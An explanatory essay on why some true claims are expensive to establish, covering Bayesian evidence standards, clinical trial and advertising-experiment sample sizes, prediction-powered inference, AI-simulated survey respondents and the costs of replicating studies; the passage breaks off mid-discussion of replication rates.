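# Which true claims are expensive to establish, and how AI changes the cost

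## What does it mean to establish a claim, and where does the cost come from?

To establish a claim is to produce evidence for it that meets a stated standard for a stated audience. Believing the claim, or even knowing it is true, is not enough. For example, a mechanic may know that a car needed new brake pads but have no evidence to show the owner. The cost of such evidence is a question for the philosophy of science, economics and law. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question more important because AI systems can do some of the checking and can also produce false articles, papers and recordings at very little cost.

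Some true claims take far more work to establish than others. Anyone on the platform with a watch can establish that the 9:14 train came in at 9:16. It took a trial called CheckMate 067 to establish that 43% of patients with metastatic melanoma, a skin cancer that has spread, were alive ten years after starting treatment with two immune drugs, ipilimumab and nivolumab. The review *Cancer survivorship in malignant melanoma* reports this figure alongside 37% for nivolumab alone. *Long-Term Outcomes With Nivolumab Plus Ipilimumab or Nivolumab Alone Versus Ipilimumab* describes how doctors randomly assigned 945 patients to one of three treatments. Someone then had to keep track of those patients for a decade.

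### Who pays for what

The cost of a claim can mean several things. Discovery cost is what it takes to find the claim and the evidence for it, and it usually falls on the claimant or whoever funds the claimant. Checking cost is what it takes readers, referees and rivals to test whether the evidence supports the claim. Certification cost is what it takes to make others accept the result, for example through peer review, a signed award or a verdict. Checking and certification together make up verification cost. Fabrication cost is what it takes to produce a false claim or item that passes a given check. It falls on the faker and can be tiny. In *VEX-Bench*, a 2026 test of AI-written misinformation, a false article costs about 0.1 cent to produce with the cheapest models and over 20 cents to check.

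The effort needed to find a claim can differ greatly from the effort needed to check it. A lost key is hard to find but easy to recognise. Someone can guess in a minute that a chemical causes cancer, but testing the guess takes perhaps twenty years.

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration charges $4,600,753 in fiscal year 2027 for a new drug application that contains clinical data and half as much for one without, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page. The fee is set under a system Congress created in 1992, so it is only a rough guide to the work of certifying a drug. The company that wants the claim accepted pays the fee once, on behalf of every doctor who will later prescribe the drug.

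Most checks have no such single payer. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) breaks the check of a scientific paper into parts. The reader has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge the methods, and keep track of the limitations. The author structures the argument once, but every reader has to rebuild it. If this takes ten hours and three hundred people need the answer, checking separately takes them three thousand hours in total. A single check that they all trust takes ten hours, which is a large part of why certification exists.

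Ma also argues that checking a paper's validity takes so much work mainly because prose hides the links between claims and evidence, and that a diagram of those links would make checking easier. That seems right for arguments. A diagram helps much less when most of the work is collecting the evidence, and it would not have shortened the ten years of CheckMate 067.

### What makes a claim expensive

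Noisy data is the most familiar source of cost. When an effect is small or rare relative to everything else going on, detecting it takes a lot of data, and the sample size largely determines the cost. The philosopher John Hardwig gives an example from particle physics in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). A team studying charmed particles, which decay very quickly, measured 300,000 events to isolate 47. The collaboration spent roughly 100 person-years building equipment and collecting the data, and the group that analysed about a third of the data then spent some 60 person-years on it.

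Money can reduce noise more easily than it can shorten a long wait. Sometimes an early sign can stand in for a late outcome. In CheckMate 067, patients whose disease had not progressed three years after they started nivolumab, with or without ipilimumab, had a ten-year melanoma-specific survival of at least 96%. So three years of follow-up may give a doctor most of the information that ten would. But it took ten years of follow-up to learn that the three-year sign was reliable.

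Establishing a drug's effect also requires estimating the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can watch the same patient both take a drug and go without it, so a survival figure alone is weak evidence of what the drug did. The trial therefore used comparison groups to estimate the counterfactual. With a minimum follow-up of 6.5 years, median survival was 72.1 months in the group that received both drugs and 19.9 months in the group that received ipilimumab alone. To make that comparison possible, 315 patients, a third of the total, received ipilimumab alone.

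Claims that something does not exist are hard to establish for a different reason. Catching one pike establishes that a lake holds pike, but no number of empty nets quite establishes that it holds none. Each empty net is evidence only to the extent that it would probably have caught a pike if there had been one. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described a broader version of this problem in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901), where he wrote that getting rid of one hypothesis often takes "the whole life's labor of a number of able men".

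An opponent may also be hiding the evidence. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the everyday advice to ask your mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. The request is free and catches a mechanic who bills for a part without replacing it. But a dishonest garage could keep a box of worn parts for such customers, so the value of the request depends on how expensive the evidence is to fake.

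Scarce expertise makes claims harder to establish even when nobody is hiding anything. Hardwig says he cannot read the books and articles that support his belief in relativity, and doubts that any amount of effort would change this. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) treat the time of qualified people as the limit on how much AI output anyone can verify. Using an economic model, they predict that the supply of such people will shrink if AI takes over the junior work through which people become experts, though they think firms and governments could still prevent this.

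Finally, a claim can be hard to establish because people disagree about its definitions. "Ten-year survival" on the two melanoma drugs is 43% counting all deaths and 52% counting only deaths from melanoma. Both numbers are clearly labeled, so the argument is short. But when people disagree about whether nuclear power plants are safe enough (an example on Hardwig's list of things he believes without having the evidence), no measurement can end the dispute until they agree on what "enough" means.

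### How much evidence is enough

A standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before an institution treats it as established. Bayes' rule, the theorem on how evidence should change a probability, gives the amount of evidence that a standard demands. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

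The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A test result that occurs for 90% of true claims and 18% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 5.

Suppose a claim starts at a probability of 10% and the standard is 95%. Its odds start at 10 to 90, or 1/9, and must reach 95 to 5, or 19, so the evidence must multiply them by 171. If each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 5 and the pieces are independent, three pieces multiply them by 125, which brings the claim to only 93%. A fourth raises the total to 625 and brings the claim to almost 99%. For example, if a net would catch a pike four times in five when the lake holds pike, and never when it does not, an empty net multiplies the odds that the lake has no pike by 5.

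This calculation depends heavily on the pieces of evidence being independent. They are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, seeing how one piece turned out doesn't help us predict another. Four newspapers that copied one agency report are worth 5 in total, the same as the report alone. If the pieces partly overlap, so that each one after the first is worth only 2, the claim needs seven pieces.

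Worse, a shared source of error can limit the total evidence. Suppose four laboratories each test a claim, always get a positive result if it is true, and get one by mistake one time in five if it is false. Each positive result alone has a likelihood ratio of 5. Now suppose half of those mistakes come from a contaminated batch of samples that went to every laboratory. If the claim is false, the bad batch alone makes every result positive one time in ten, so the combined likelihood ratio can never exceed 10, however many laboratories run the test. The claim that began at 10% cannot rise above about 53% without evidence that does not depend on that batch. Catalini et al. have this worry about AI systems that check the work of other AI systems. Their blind spots may be correlated, in which case a second opinion adds confidence without adding much evidence.

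Fabrication weakens evidence by making it more common among false claims. The test result that turns up for 90% of true claims and 18% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 5. If forgery becomes easy enough that half of all false claims come with such a result, the ratio drops to 1.8, and a claim that used to need four such results needs nine. People making true claims honestly have to gather the extra evidence too. Ma makes a similar point about scientific papers, where the labour of writing something plausible used to act as a rough filter.

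### When to pay, and when to rely on someone else

Peirce thought that choosing what to test was fundamentally a question of economy. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he described a flood of hypotheses, each of which takes time, energy and money to test. He advised testing a hypothesis that takes two or three days before one that takes a month, even if the quick one is much less likely to be right. For example, suppose the quick hypothesis takes 3 days to test and has a 20% chance of being right, and the slow one takes 30 days and has a 50% chance. At most one is right, so you stop if the first test succeeds. Testing the quick one first takes 27 days on average, and testing the slow one first takes 31.5. With the other numbers unchanged, it is faster to start with the quick one as long as its chance is above 5%.

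He also saw that inquiry should stop somewhere. In *Economy of Research*, a passage from his papers, he observed that as knowledge becomes fuller and more precise, its value rises ever more slowly and its cost ever faster. Returns diminish even when every piece of evidence costs the same. In the example above, successive pieces worth 5 take the claim from 10% to 36%, 74%, 93%, 98.6% and 99.7%. The fifth piece costs as much as the second but adds about one percentage point instead of 38. Whether it is worth getting depends on what a mistake would cost, which is why courts set different standards for different kinds of case.

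Hardwig's concern was that most people never gather any of this evidence themselves. His thesis is that a layman can rationally believe something because he has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. He argued that this is a strange sort of reason because it doesn't strengthen the case for the claim itself, and a chain of such appeals has to end with somebody who actually holds the evidence. A Bayesian may object that an expert's word is evidence for the layman, since experts assert true things more often than false ones. Hardwig foresaw the objection and attributed it to a disagreement about the word "evidence", but he insisted that the layman's reasons depend on the expert's. This is the independence problem again, since a thousand people who trust the same physicist provide no more support for a claim than that physicist alone.

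He granted that deference to experts has limits. A layman can be fooled by impostors, has no good way to decide when the best experts disagree, and can fairly ask whether an expert has a stake in the answer. Checking on one expert generally means asking another, so the layman then depends on both.

Sometimes the expert who judges what a buyer needs is also selling it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives the examples of clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) uses the term "credence qualities" for those that remain expensive to judge even after the purchase. After a repair, for example, a car's owner can see that it runs again but not whether a cheaper repair would have worked as well. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss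 study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The difference seems to come from patients being unable to check whether they need surgery, though doctors' families may also differ in health or in their taste for surgery.

Economists disagree about whether competition keeps sellers honest. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers have reason to be honest when customers are alike, when it is more economical for the same expert to diagnose and repair, and when customers can either verify which treatment they received or hold the seller liable for one that fails. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), customers differ in how hard they find it to search and how much they mind waiting, and none can judge the service before or after receiving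 it. That market has no equilibrium without fraud. Sellers' honesty therefore depends heavily on whether buyers have some easy check, even one as crude as the old part in the trunk.

The idea also applies to work that people buy from AI systems. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) proposes that when knowledge-intensive work is done with AI, nobody may be able to tell whether the output is correct, even after using it, unless an expert evaluates it. If the difficulty exists only because no one has invested in evaluation tools, better tools should reduce it.

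## Why are statistical and causal findings expensive, and can AI get them from less data?

When noise makes a finding expensive, a researcher can calculate in advance how much data she needs. Suppose she wants to know whether a drug or an advertisement changes some outcome. She randomly assigns people to two groups, treats one group and compares the averages. The untreated group's average estimates what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment. But the averages would differ a little by chance even if the treatment did nothing, so she needs enough people to make that chance difference small compared with the effect.

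### How many people a comparison needs

Let n be the number of people in each group, σ the standard deviation of the outcome and Δ the true effect. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/n), the typical amount by which chance moves it. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time if the treatment does nothing.

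Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and the usual target is 80%. The measured difference scatters around the true effect, and 80% of the time it lands higher than a point 0.84 standard errors below that effect. So for the study to pass the 1.96 mark 80% of the time, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

Δ = 2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

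Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 16 × σ²/Δ²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about a 1.4 cm difference in average height between two groups of men, takes about 400 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,600. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, which is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

Power also determines how strongly a significant result supports a claim. With 80% power, tests give a significant result for 80% of real effects and 5% of absent ones, so the likelihood ratio is 16, and a significant result would raise a claim's probability from 10% to 64%. With 20% power, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises only to 31%.

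### Measuring whether advertising pays

The returns to online advertising are hard to measure precisely, even though a website can randomly show an ad to millions of people and a shop already records what each customer buys. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 randomised ad experiments with large American retailers and brokerages, which together spent $2.8 million on the ads. The median confidence interval for the return on investment (the profit from the ads as a percentage of their cost) was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a firm could not tell from a typical experiment whether it had made a good profit or lost much of what it spent.

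Returns to advertising are hard to measure because people's purchases vary so much. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, a 2013 draft, describes a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per customer. Customers spend $7 on average over the two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75. If the shop keeps half of each sale as gross profit, the ads must raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. By the rule above, detecting a 35-cent increase takes 16 × (75/0.35)², or about 735,000 people per group.

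That sample is only large enough to show that the ads had some effect. At 14 cents a customer, the campaign breaks even if it raises sales by 28 cents per customer and earns a 10% return if it raises them by 30.8 cents. Detecting that 2.8-cent difference takes about 115 million people per group and $16 million of advertising. The two groups together would be about two thirds of the American population.

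Only three of the 25 actual experiments were large enough to distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, and the median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people to do so. The median experiment for financial firms, where a person either opens a lucrative account or spends nothing, would have needed 1,241 times as many. Lewis and Rao warn that their figures may not apply to small firms or new products.

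Small experiments can also mislead. With 200,000 people in the typical campaign, the expected difference is only 1.04 standard errors. The test requires 1.65 standard errors, a slightly looser threshold than usual, so it misses the effect 74% of the time, and any result that passes overstates the true effect by nearly 60% or more. This is one reason published effects often shrink when somebody repeats the study.

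Data on people who saw an ad and people who did not is plentiful, but comparing the two groups without an experiment can give a misleading estimate of the ad's effect, because advertisers choose whom to target. Lewis and Rao consider an ad that costs half a cent per view and earns $30 for each customer it wins over, so it breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000. If the people who see it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that difference is about 600 times larger than the effect the ad needs to break even. Collecting more data of this kind reduces the noise but does not reduce the error from targeting.

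### What a clinical trial costs

The same arithmetic applies to clinical trials, but each extra person costs far more than a web page view. *From Signal to Certainty*, a review about trials for chronic lung disease, puts the median cost of a pivotal trial, the kind that drug approval rests on, at about $19 million. The middle half of trials cost between $12 million and $33 million. The $4.6 million fee for a new drug application is about a quarter of the cost of a median trial. Estimates vary widely, though. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* found published medians of $19 million to $200 million for one phase 3 trial, the last large trial before approval. These medians exclude the cost of failed drugs.

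Companies rarely disclose what a particular trial cost, and these industry averages combine recruitment costs, which rise with the number of patients, and monitoring costs, which rise with the number of patients multiplied by how long doctors follow them. *From Signal to Certainty* puts the cost at $5.9 million for trials of 100 patients or fewer and up to $77.2 million for those with more than 1,000. The average phase 3 trial enrols about 630 people and lasts 38 months. Dividing $19 million by 630 gives very roughly $30,000 per patient, though the two figures come from different sets of trials.

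Failing to recruit enough patients is also one of the most commonly cited reasons trials fail, according to *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (2026). So requiring fewer patients can determine whether a company finishes a trial.

The cost of waiting is easier to see over a drug's whole development. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* covers drugs made from living cells or organisms. The median time from the first clinical trial to approval was 7.9 years, and about 83% of the investment came during the clinical trials. The startups spent a median of $304 million per approved drug, including the money lost on failures. Adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while their money was tied up raises this to $874 million. In this calculation, that return,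 which reflects both time and risk, makes up more than half of the total.

### Stretching a small set of real measurements

AI predictions can be much cheaper than measurements. A model can judge from satellite images whether a plot of rainforest has lost its trees, while a surveyor has to travel there. But if the model tends to miss small clearings, it will underestimate forest loss, and averaging over a million plots instead of a thousand won't remove that error.

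Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a way to use the cheap predictions without trusting them. The researcher needs a small labelled sample, in which she knows both the true value and the model's prediction, and a large unlabelled one with predictions only. She then calculates

estimate = mean prediction on the unlabelled cases + mean of (true value − prediction) on the labelled cases

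Suppose the model classifies 20% of 100,000 plots as cleared. Surveyors visit 400 plots chosen at random and find that 26% are cleared, where the model had predicted 21%. The model was 5 points too low on those plots, so the estimate is 25%. The variance of the estimate, which determines the width of the confidence interval, has two parts:

variance = variance of (true value − prediction)/n + variance of the predictions/N

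Here n is the number of labelled cases and N the number of unlabelled ones. When N is very large, the second part is close to zero, and the variance is roughly the variance of the model's errors divided by n. With labels alone, it would be the variance of the true values divided by n. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors one of 0.6, the variance falls from 1/n to 0.36/n, so 360 field visits combined with the model's predictions give about the same precision as 1,000 visits alone.

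*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of labels needed falls by about R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. In the example, the correlation between prediction and truth is 0.8, so R² is 64%. The reduction drops to 25% at a correlation of 0.5 and 9% at 0.3.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on six datasets for which they already had the true values. They hid most of the labels and counted how many the method needed to show a known effect.

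| Question | Labels needed alone | Labels needed with predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are certain chemical changes to proteins more common in their disordered regions? | 799 | 316 | 40% |
| Do more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms? | 449 | 189 | 42% |
| Has the Amazon lost forest? | 35 | 21 | 60% |
| Income analysis | 282 | 177 | 63% |
| Health insurance analysis | 6,653 | 5,569 | 84% |
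| Is median gene expression above a set level? | 900 | 764 | 85% |

They also treated the predictions as real measurements. In every application, the resulting confidence interval was narrow and missed the true value.

The method guarantees a statistically valid answer, but not that the researcher will need fewer labels. *PPI++* (2023) notes that bad predictions can make the interval wider than the one from labels alone. To limit this, it multiplies every prediction by a weight, chosen from the data, that falls towards zero when the predictions are useless. But the researcher has to estimate that weight from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) works out how good the predictions must be to improve on the labels alone. For data that follows a bell curve, the correlation between predictions and labels has to exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 100. This threshold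 is easy to meet with hundreds of labels, but it can matter when each label is a patient with a rare disease and there are few of them.

In the basic version of the method, the guarantee also requires that the labelled cases be a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones and that the model was not trained on them. If surveyors visit only the plots near roads, for example, they measure the model's errors there, which may differ from its errors elsewhere.

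### Prognostic models in trials

Drug companies can use a similar idea to shrink a trial. In prognostic covariate adjustment, a company trains a model on patients from earlier trials who did not receive the new drug. The model uses only information from before treatment to predict how each new patient would do without the drug. The company finalizes the model before it sees the new trial's results, then includes the prediction as a variable in the analysis. If the model predicted that a patient would decline quickly and she did, the analysis doesn't treat her decline as noise.

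A poor model does little harm here because the drug is still assigned at random. Bad predictions make the adjustment less useful but don't favour either group. This helps explain why regulators accept the method. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) cites a favourable opinion from the European Medicines Agency and American guidance consistent with it.

The savings so far are modest. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* describes a retrospective analysis of AWARE, an Alzheimer's trial, in which the adjustment cut the unexplained variance by about 9% to 15% on selected cognitive outcomes. A similar reduction would let an average phase 3 trial of 630 people enroll 57 to 95 fewer patients, saving up to about $3 million at a rough average of $30,000 each. The true saving is probably smaller, since some trial costs do not depend on the number of patients.

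A bolder proposal is to drop the control group, give every patient the drug, and use a model's predictions in place of results from untreated patients. *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* (2026) examines this approach, with case studies in the nerve diseases ALS and Huntington's. The design is appealing when patients are few and dying, but it gives up the protection of random assignment, so any bias in the model also biases the estimated effect of the drug.

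*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) shows how large that risk can be. It describes an attempt to make the results of a trial called DEVOTE more precise by adding patients from an insurance database who met the trial's entry criteria. DEVOTE had randomly assigned 7,637 people with type 2 diabetes to one of two insulins. Simply pooling the two sets of patients reversed the direction of the trial's estimate at two years. A more careful method estimated the bias by comparing the outside patients with the trial's own, and corrected for it. At 18 months, the estimated difference in heart attacks, strokes and similar events was −0.70 percentage points from the trial alone (confidence interval −1.89 to 0.48) and −0.65 with the corrected method (−1.29 to −0.001).

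The outside data roughly halved the width of the interval, but only because the trial had randomised patients to compare it with. The corrected result barely excludes zero, and it is exploratory because nobody had specified the analysis before the trial.

### Simulated survey respondents

People are also the main expense in surveys. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to Tewari's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. Pew Research Center, which runs its own panel, pays respondents an average of $11 per survey, so the payments alone would come to $11,000 for 1,000 people. Some firms now offer to replace respondents with a language model. They give the model a description of a person, sometimes with that person's earlier answers, and ask it how the person would respond. These firms are open about the substitution,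 unlike the bots that pose as human respondents to collect the reward.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a promising early study that used interview transcripts to simulate over 1,000 people and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on a long-running American social survey. Tests on existing surveys can be misleading, however, because the model may have read about the results during training.

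Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this problem because Verasight froze its forecasts five weeks before the vote. It used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states. The forecasts missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root-mean-square error) and picked 9 of the 14 winners. Polling averages from the same day missed by 6.4 points and picked 10. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, but the gap it reports is not large. The simulation also relied on real data, including the 2024 election results and Pew's figures on party identification.

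Elections are close to the best case for simulating poll respondents with AI, since pollsters ask about them constantly. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

On its worst question, the simulation did about as well as asking 15 people picked at random. For a question that splits people evenly, a random sample of 15 has a standard error of about 13 points, compared with 4 points for a sample of 156. A pollster can't fix the simulation's error by simulating more people, because a larger sample reduces only chance error. Morris and colleagues found that neither more data nor bigger models helped.

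The errors are worse within subgroups, and they don't all run in the same direction. In Pew's own test, which Smith (2026) describes in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, simulated surveys did poorly overall and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. A further chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. In Verasight's Senate test, simulated respondents got the direction of most differences right but made them too small. A client who buys only the simulation therefore does not know which way to adjust it.

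How well a simulation appears to perform also depends on what it is compared with. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) gave three models between 20% and 80% of the known human answers and asked them to predict the rest. The models generally beat two simple methods based on the similarity of the questions' wording. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used a harder comparison, scoring 37 models on how well they reproduced real survey data. The best model scored 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a standard statistical model fitted to other respondents' answers and 0.89 for the real answers of the same people. The paper advises that a language model is good enough for a pilot study, to see which direction an effect is likely to run, but not for replacing a human sample or calculating statistical power.

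A better use is to correct the simulated answers with a smaller human sample. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) does this with prediction-powered inference, which treats the simulated answers as predictions and the human ones as labels. The savings depend on how strongly the two correlate. On a question that splits people evenly, a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 human answers, or 1,600 if the simulated answers have a correlation of 0.6 with the real ones. That saves about $10,000 at Pew's rate, but the pollster still has to find and pay 1,600 people. A separate estimate for a small group, such as young independents, needs enough real answers from that group.

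### Rare events and long waits

AI predictions help much less when outcomes are rare. By the sample-size rule, showing that a drug halves a 50% risk takes about 56 people per group, while showing that it halves a 2% risk takes about 2,400, because most people in either group will never have the event. A model that could sort patients into two equal halves, one with a 3% risk and one with a 1% risk, would be useful to a doctor. But it would explain only about half a percent of the variation in who has the event, so using it to adjust the analysis would barely reduce the number of patients needed.

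The company could instead use the model to enrol only the high-risk half, which cuts the sample by about a third. But it then has to screen two people for every one it enrols, and the trial gives direct evidence only about high-risk patients.

Better predictions shorten a trial's recruitment but not its follow-up. A trial that needs 800 patients, enrols 20 a month and follows each for 18 months would take 58 months. If a prognostic model cut the sample by 15%, recruitment would take 34 months instead of 40, and the whole trial would take 52.

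The remaining option is to use an early sign, such as the three-year one in CheckMate 067, in place of the late outcome. An AI model might find better signs than doctors have, perhaps in scans or blood tests. But no patient on a new kind of drug has reached the late outcome yet, so the model has to learn the signs from older drugs, and they may not predict outcomes for the new one.

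## What does it cost to replicate a scientific study, and when is it worth paying for?

The cheapest way to check a published finding is usually a reproduction, which reruns the original analysis on the original data to see whether the same numbers come out. A robustness check analyses the same data in other reasonable ways to see whether the finding holds. A replication tests the claim again with new data, so it usually costs the most.

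Each check can catch errors that cheaper ones miss. Suppose a study finds that pupils who eat breakfast get better marks. A reproduction would catch a number copied wrongly into a table. A robustness check might show that the result disappears when the analysis includes pupils who missed an exam. Only a replication with other pupils could show that the original sample happened to be unusual. Even a replication can miss some errors. If richer parents are more likely both to serve breakfast and to pay for tutors, a second sample will have the same misleading pattern.

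Institutions use these words differently. *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), a plan from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), uses "reproducibility" to mean getting consistent results through several different methods, which is much harder than rerunning an analysis.

### Checks that reuse the original data

Reproducing a paper's results can be as easy as rerunning its code, but only if the authors have shared their code and data. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018. They could get it from the authors for only 24% of the papers, with a high of 54% in political science and a low of 3% in education. Their study is part of SCORE, a programme on the credibility of social and behavioural research that began in 2019 with money from DARPA,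 the American military's research agency.

Checkers' success in reproducing results depended heavily on what the authors had shared. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that checkers with both data and code came within about 15% of the published results for 91% of papers and matched them exactly for 77%. When they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as the census, the figures were 38% and 11%. A checker who has to guess at a missing step may guess differently from the authors, so those failures don't show that the papers were wrong.

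Some journals now require authors to share their data and code. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research, led a study of 110 papers that appeared in 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading economics and political science journals with this rule. The checkers reproduced the published results 85% of the time, according to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026). The rate is probably lower across the two fields as a whole, because most of their journals have no such rule.

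The same teams then varied the analyses, for example by adding control variables or dropping outliers. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72% remained significant in the same direction. The rate was 78% when they changed how they measured the main explanatory variable and 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome. The median effect was 99% of its published size, so many of the results that lost significance were probably already close to the threshold.

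They also found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, including large numbers of duplicated observations and mislabelled treatments. Not all of these errors changed the conclusions. A reproduction alone can easily miss them, because rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty number.

The teams spent an average of 13 active days on each paper, though the time varied widely. At an assumed $600 a day, 13 days of one researcher's time would cost about $8,000, and more if several team members worked on each of those days. Much of this labour is voluntary. By late 2025 the institute had organised 80 "replication games" with more than 3,500 participants. At these one-day events, small teams each check a paper. Teams with more coding experience found the results less robust, which suggests that less experienced teams missed problems.

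In SCORE's own robustness study, at least five independent analysts reanalyzed each of 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, found no effect or an inconclusive one 24% of the time, and found the opposite 2% of the time. They matched the size of the original effect less often, with only 34% of the reanalyses coming within 0.05 standard deviations of it.

### What it cost to repeat cancer experiments

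In 2012, scientists at the drug company Amgen reported that they could confirm only six of 53 breakthrough papers on cancer and blood diseases, according to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (2026) in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, publicly tested influential findings. Its team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed 50, from 23 papers.

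*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes the problems the team faced in trying to repeat 193 experiments. No original paper described any of the experiments fully enough for another laboratory to repeat it without asking the original authors questions. Those authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and unhelpful or silent for 32%. For 136 experiments the team needed a special material, such as a cell line, that it could not buy or get from a repository, and the authors offered to share it for 94 of them. In one case the authors agreed to send a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), but the legal agreement was still not settled after more than a year, so the team made the plasmid from scratch.

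The team got plans for 87 experiments through peer review but started only 76. Two thirds of those needed changes along the way. In one, tumour cells that should have glowed inside mice did not, so the team had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study to find the right timing.

The replications took an average of 197 weeks, or nearly four years, from choosing a paper to acceptance of the finished replication. Laboratory work took 90 of those weeks, and designing the experiments, collecting materials, analysing data, writing and waiting for reviewers took the other 107.

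The project spent $1,524,640 on replication experiments and reported an average of $52,574 per replication study. The total divided by that average is 29, the number of papers whose replication plans passed review, so the average is per paper, although the team elsewhere describes it as a cost per experiment. The total comes to about $30,500 for each of the 50 completed experiments, including the money spent on experiments that the team abandoned.

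The team had budgeted $25,000 per paper, less than half the final cost. Even the final figure leaves out project administration, donated materials and discounts from some laboratories. These experiments used cells and mice, which cost less to study than patients. Repeating a median pivotal drug trial would cost about $19 million.

The replications mostly found weaker effects than the original studies. The Center for Open Science, which ran the project with the company Science Exchange, reports that effects were 85% smaller on average and that 46% of them passed more tests of successful replication than they failed. Original positive findings replicated 40% of the time, and original findings of no effect replicated 80% of the time.

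### What SCORE found

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. Researchers tested each claim with either new data or existing data that the original authors had not used. They got a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original for 55% of the claims. Some papers contributed several claims, and the figure is 49% when the results are weighted by paper.

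*Can machines determine the credibility of research claims?* (2019) reports that DARPA's agreement with the Center for Open Science was potentially worth more than $7.6 million over three years. The cost of each replication is hard to work out from that total because the centre's work also included sampling thousands of papers and running the reproductions.

The success rate also depends on how researchers define success. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 measures, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new evidence and testing whether the combined effect is significant, which favours success because the original results were already positive. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect falls inside the replication's confidence interval. Even a clear effect in the same direction will fail that test if it is much smaller than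 the original.

Many of the effects were in fact much smaller. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, and this makes a large difference to the cost of checking. The standard error of a small correlation is about 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the study. By the same reasoning as for comparing two groups, detecting a correlation r with 80% power takes

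n ≈ (2.8/r)²

With a small correction, this gives about 120 people for a correlation of 0.25 and 780 for a correlation of 0.10. A researcher who recruited 120 people because the published correlation was 0.25 would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.10 about four times in five.

Original studies may have overstated their effects because journals prefer significant results. The median original sample was 206. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size would detect it only about 30% of the time, because a measured correlation has to reach about 0.14 to count as significant. Every study that did detect it would therefore overstate it by at least a third.

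### Does half failing mean that half are false?

SCORE's replications were large enough to have a median power of 99.6%, so they should almost always have detected an effect of the published size. If real effects were as large as published, a success rate of 49% would mean that about 48% of the claims were true, since a few false claims would pass by luck.

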